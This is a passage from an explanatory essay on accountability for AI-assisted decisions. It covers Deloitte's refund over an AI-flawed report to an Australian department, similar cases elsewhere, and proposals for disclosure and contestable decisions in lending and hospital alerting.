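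The letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released also show why a record of AI use matters. On 2 September, Deloitte wrote that it had told the department the cause of the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause. In its first letter, Deloitte described a review in line with its training and policies, but in October its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). A log of which tool produced which text, and who checked it, would have settled much of this on the first day.

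The department had some leverage because the contract made the final payment depend on a report of professional quality. It demanded that payment back, A$97,587 of a fee of about A$440,000. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings were unaffected. In its letter about the corrections, Deloitte said the new version disclosed the AI tool used to analyse code, but did not mention disclosing the tools that had caused the errors.

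Fortune (2025) reported allegations about a Deloitte report for a Canadian government. A watchdog there later said it had no power to investigate the firm's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). In October 2026, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund over a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

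### Telling people and letting them contest the decision

A government department can reclaim a fee, but a person who is refused a loan or given the wrong treatment may not know that an AI was involved. A line in a privacy policy saying that the bank "may use automated tools" won't help the translator. Her refusal letter should explain that software estimated her risk of default at 12%, that the bank's limit is 8%, and that a named officer made the decision. It should list the main information behind the estimate, such as two months of low income and a debt in her name, so that she can see that the debt belongs to someone else. The letter should also say where to send evidence and when to expect an answer.

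Liu proposes that organisations settle five things before anyone challenges a decision: who may raise a challenge, who must respond, what reasons and evidence they owe, what will trigger a review without a complaint, and what can change as a result. Liu's example is a patient who goes into septic shock after the software gives no alert, and who later complains of a delayed diagnosis. The hospital would need to name someone to respond, use its own test results and the patient's scores to explain why no alert appeared, and decide whether to change the alert threshold. It would also correct the patient's record. Patients in septic shock can't object at the time, so relatives must be able to, and the hospital should review such cases even if nobody complains. Liu's scheme is untested, but a hospital could try it on a few past complaints.

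Someone other than the original decision-maker should handle the challenge, and should read the evidence before seeing the AI's output. Otherwise the same advice may mislead both of them. The reply has to address the points the challenger raised. If the bank finds that the translator's debt came from a fault in matching names, it should reconsider her loan and search for other applicants affected by the same fault. Most of them will not have complained, because their letters gave them no reason to suspect a mistake.
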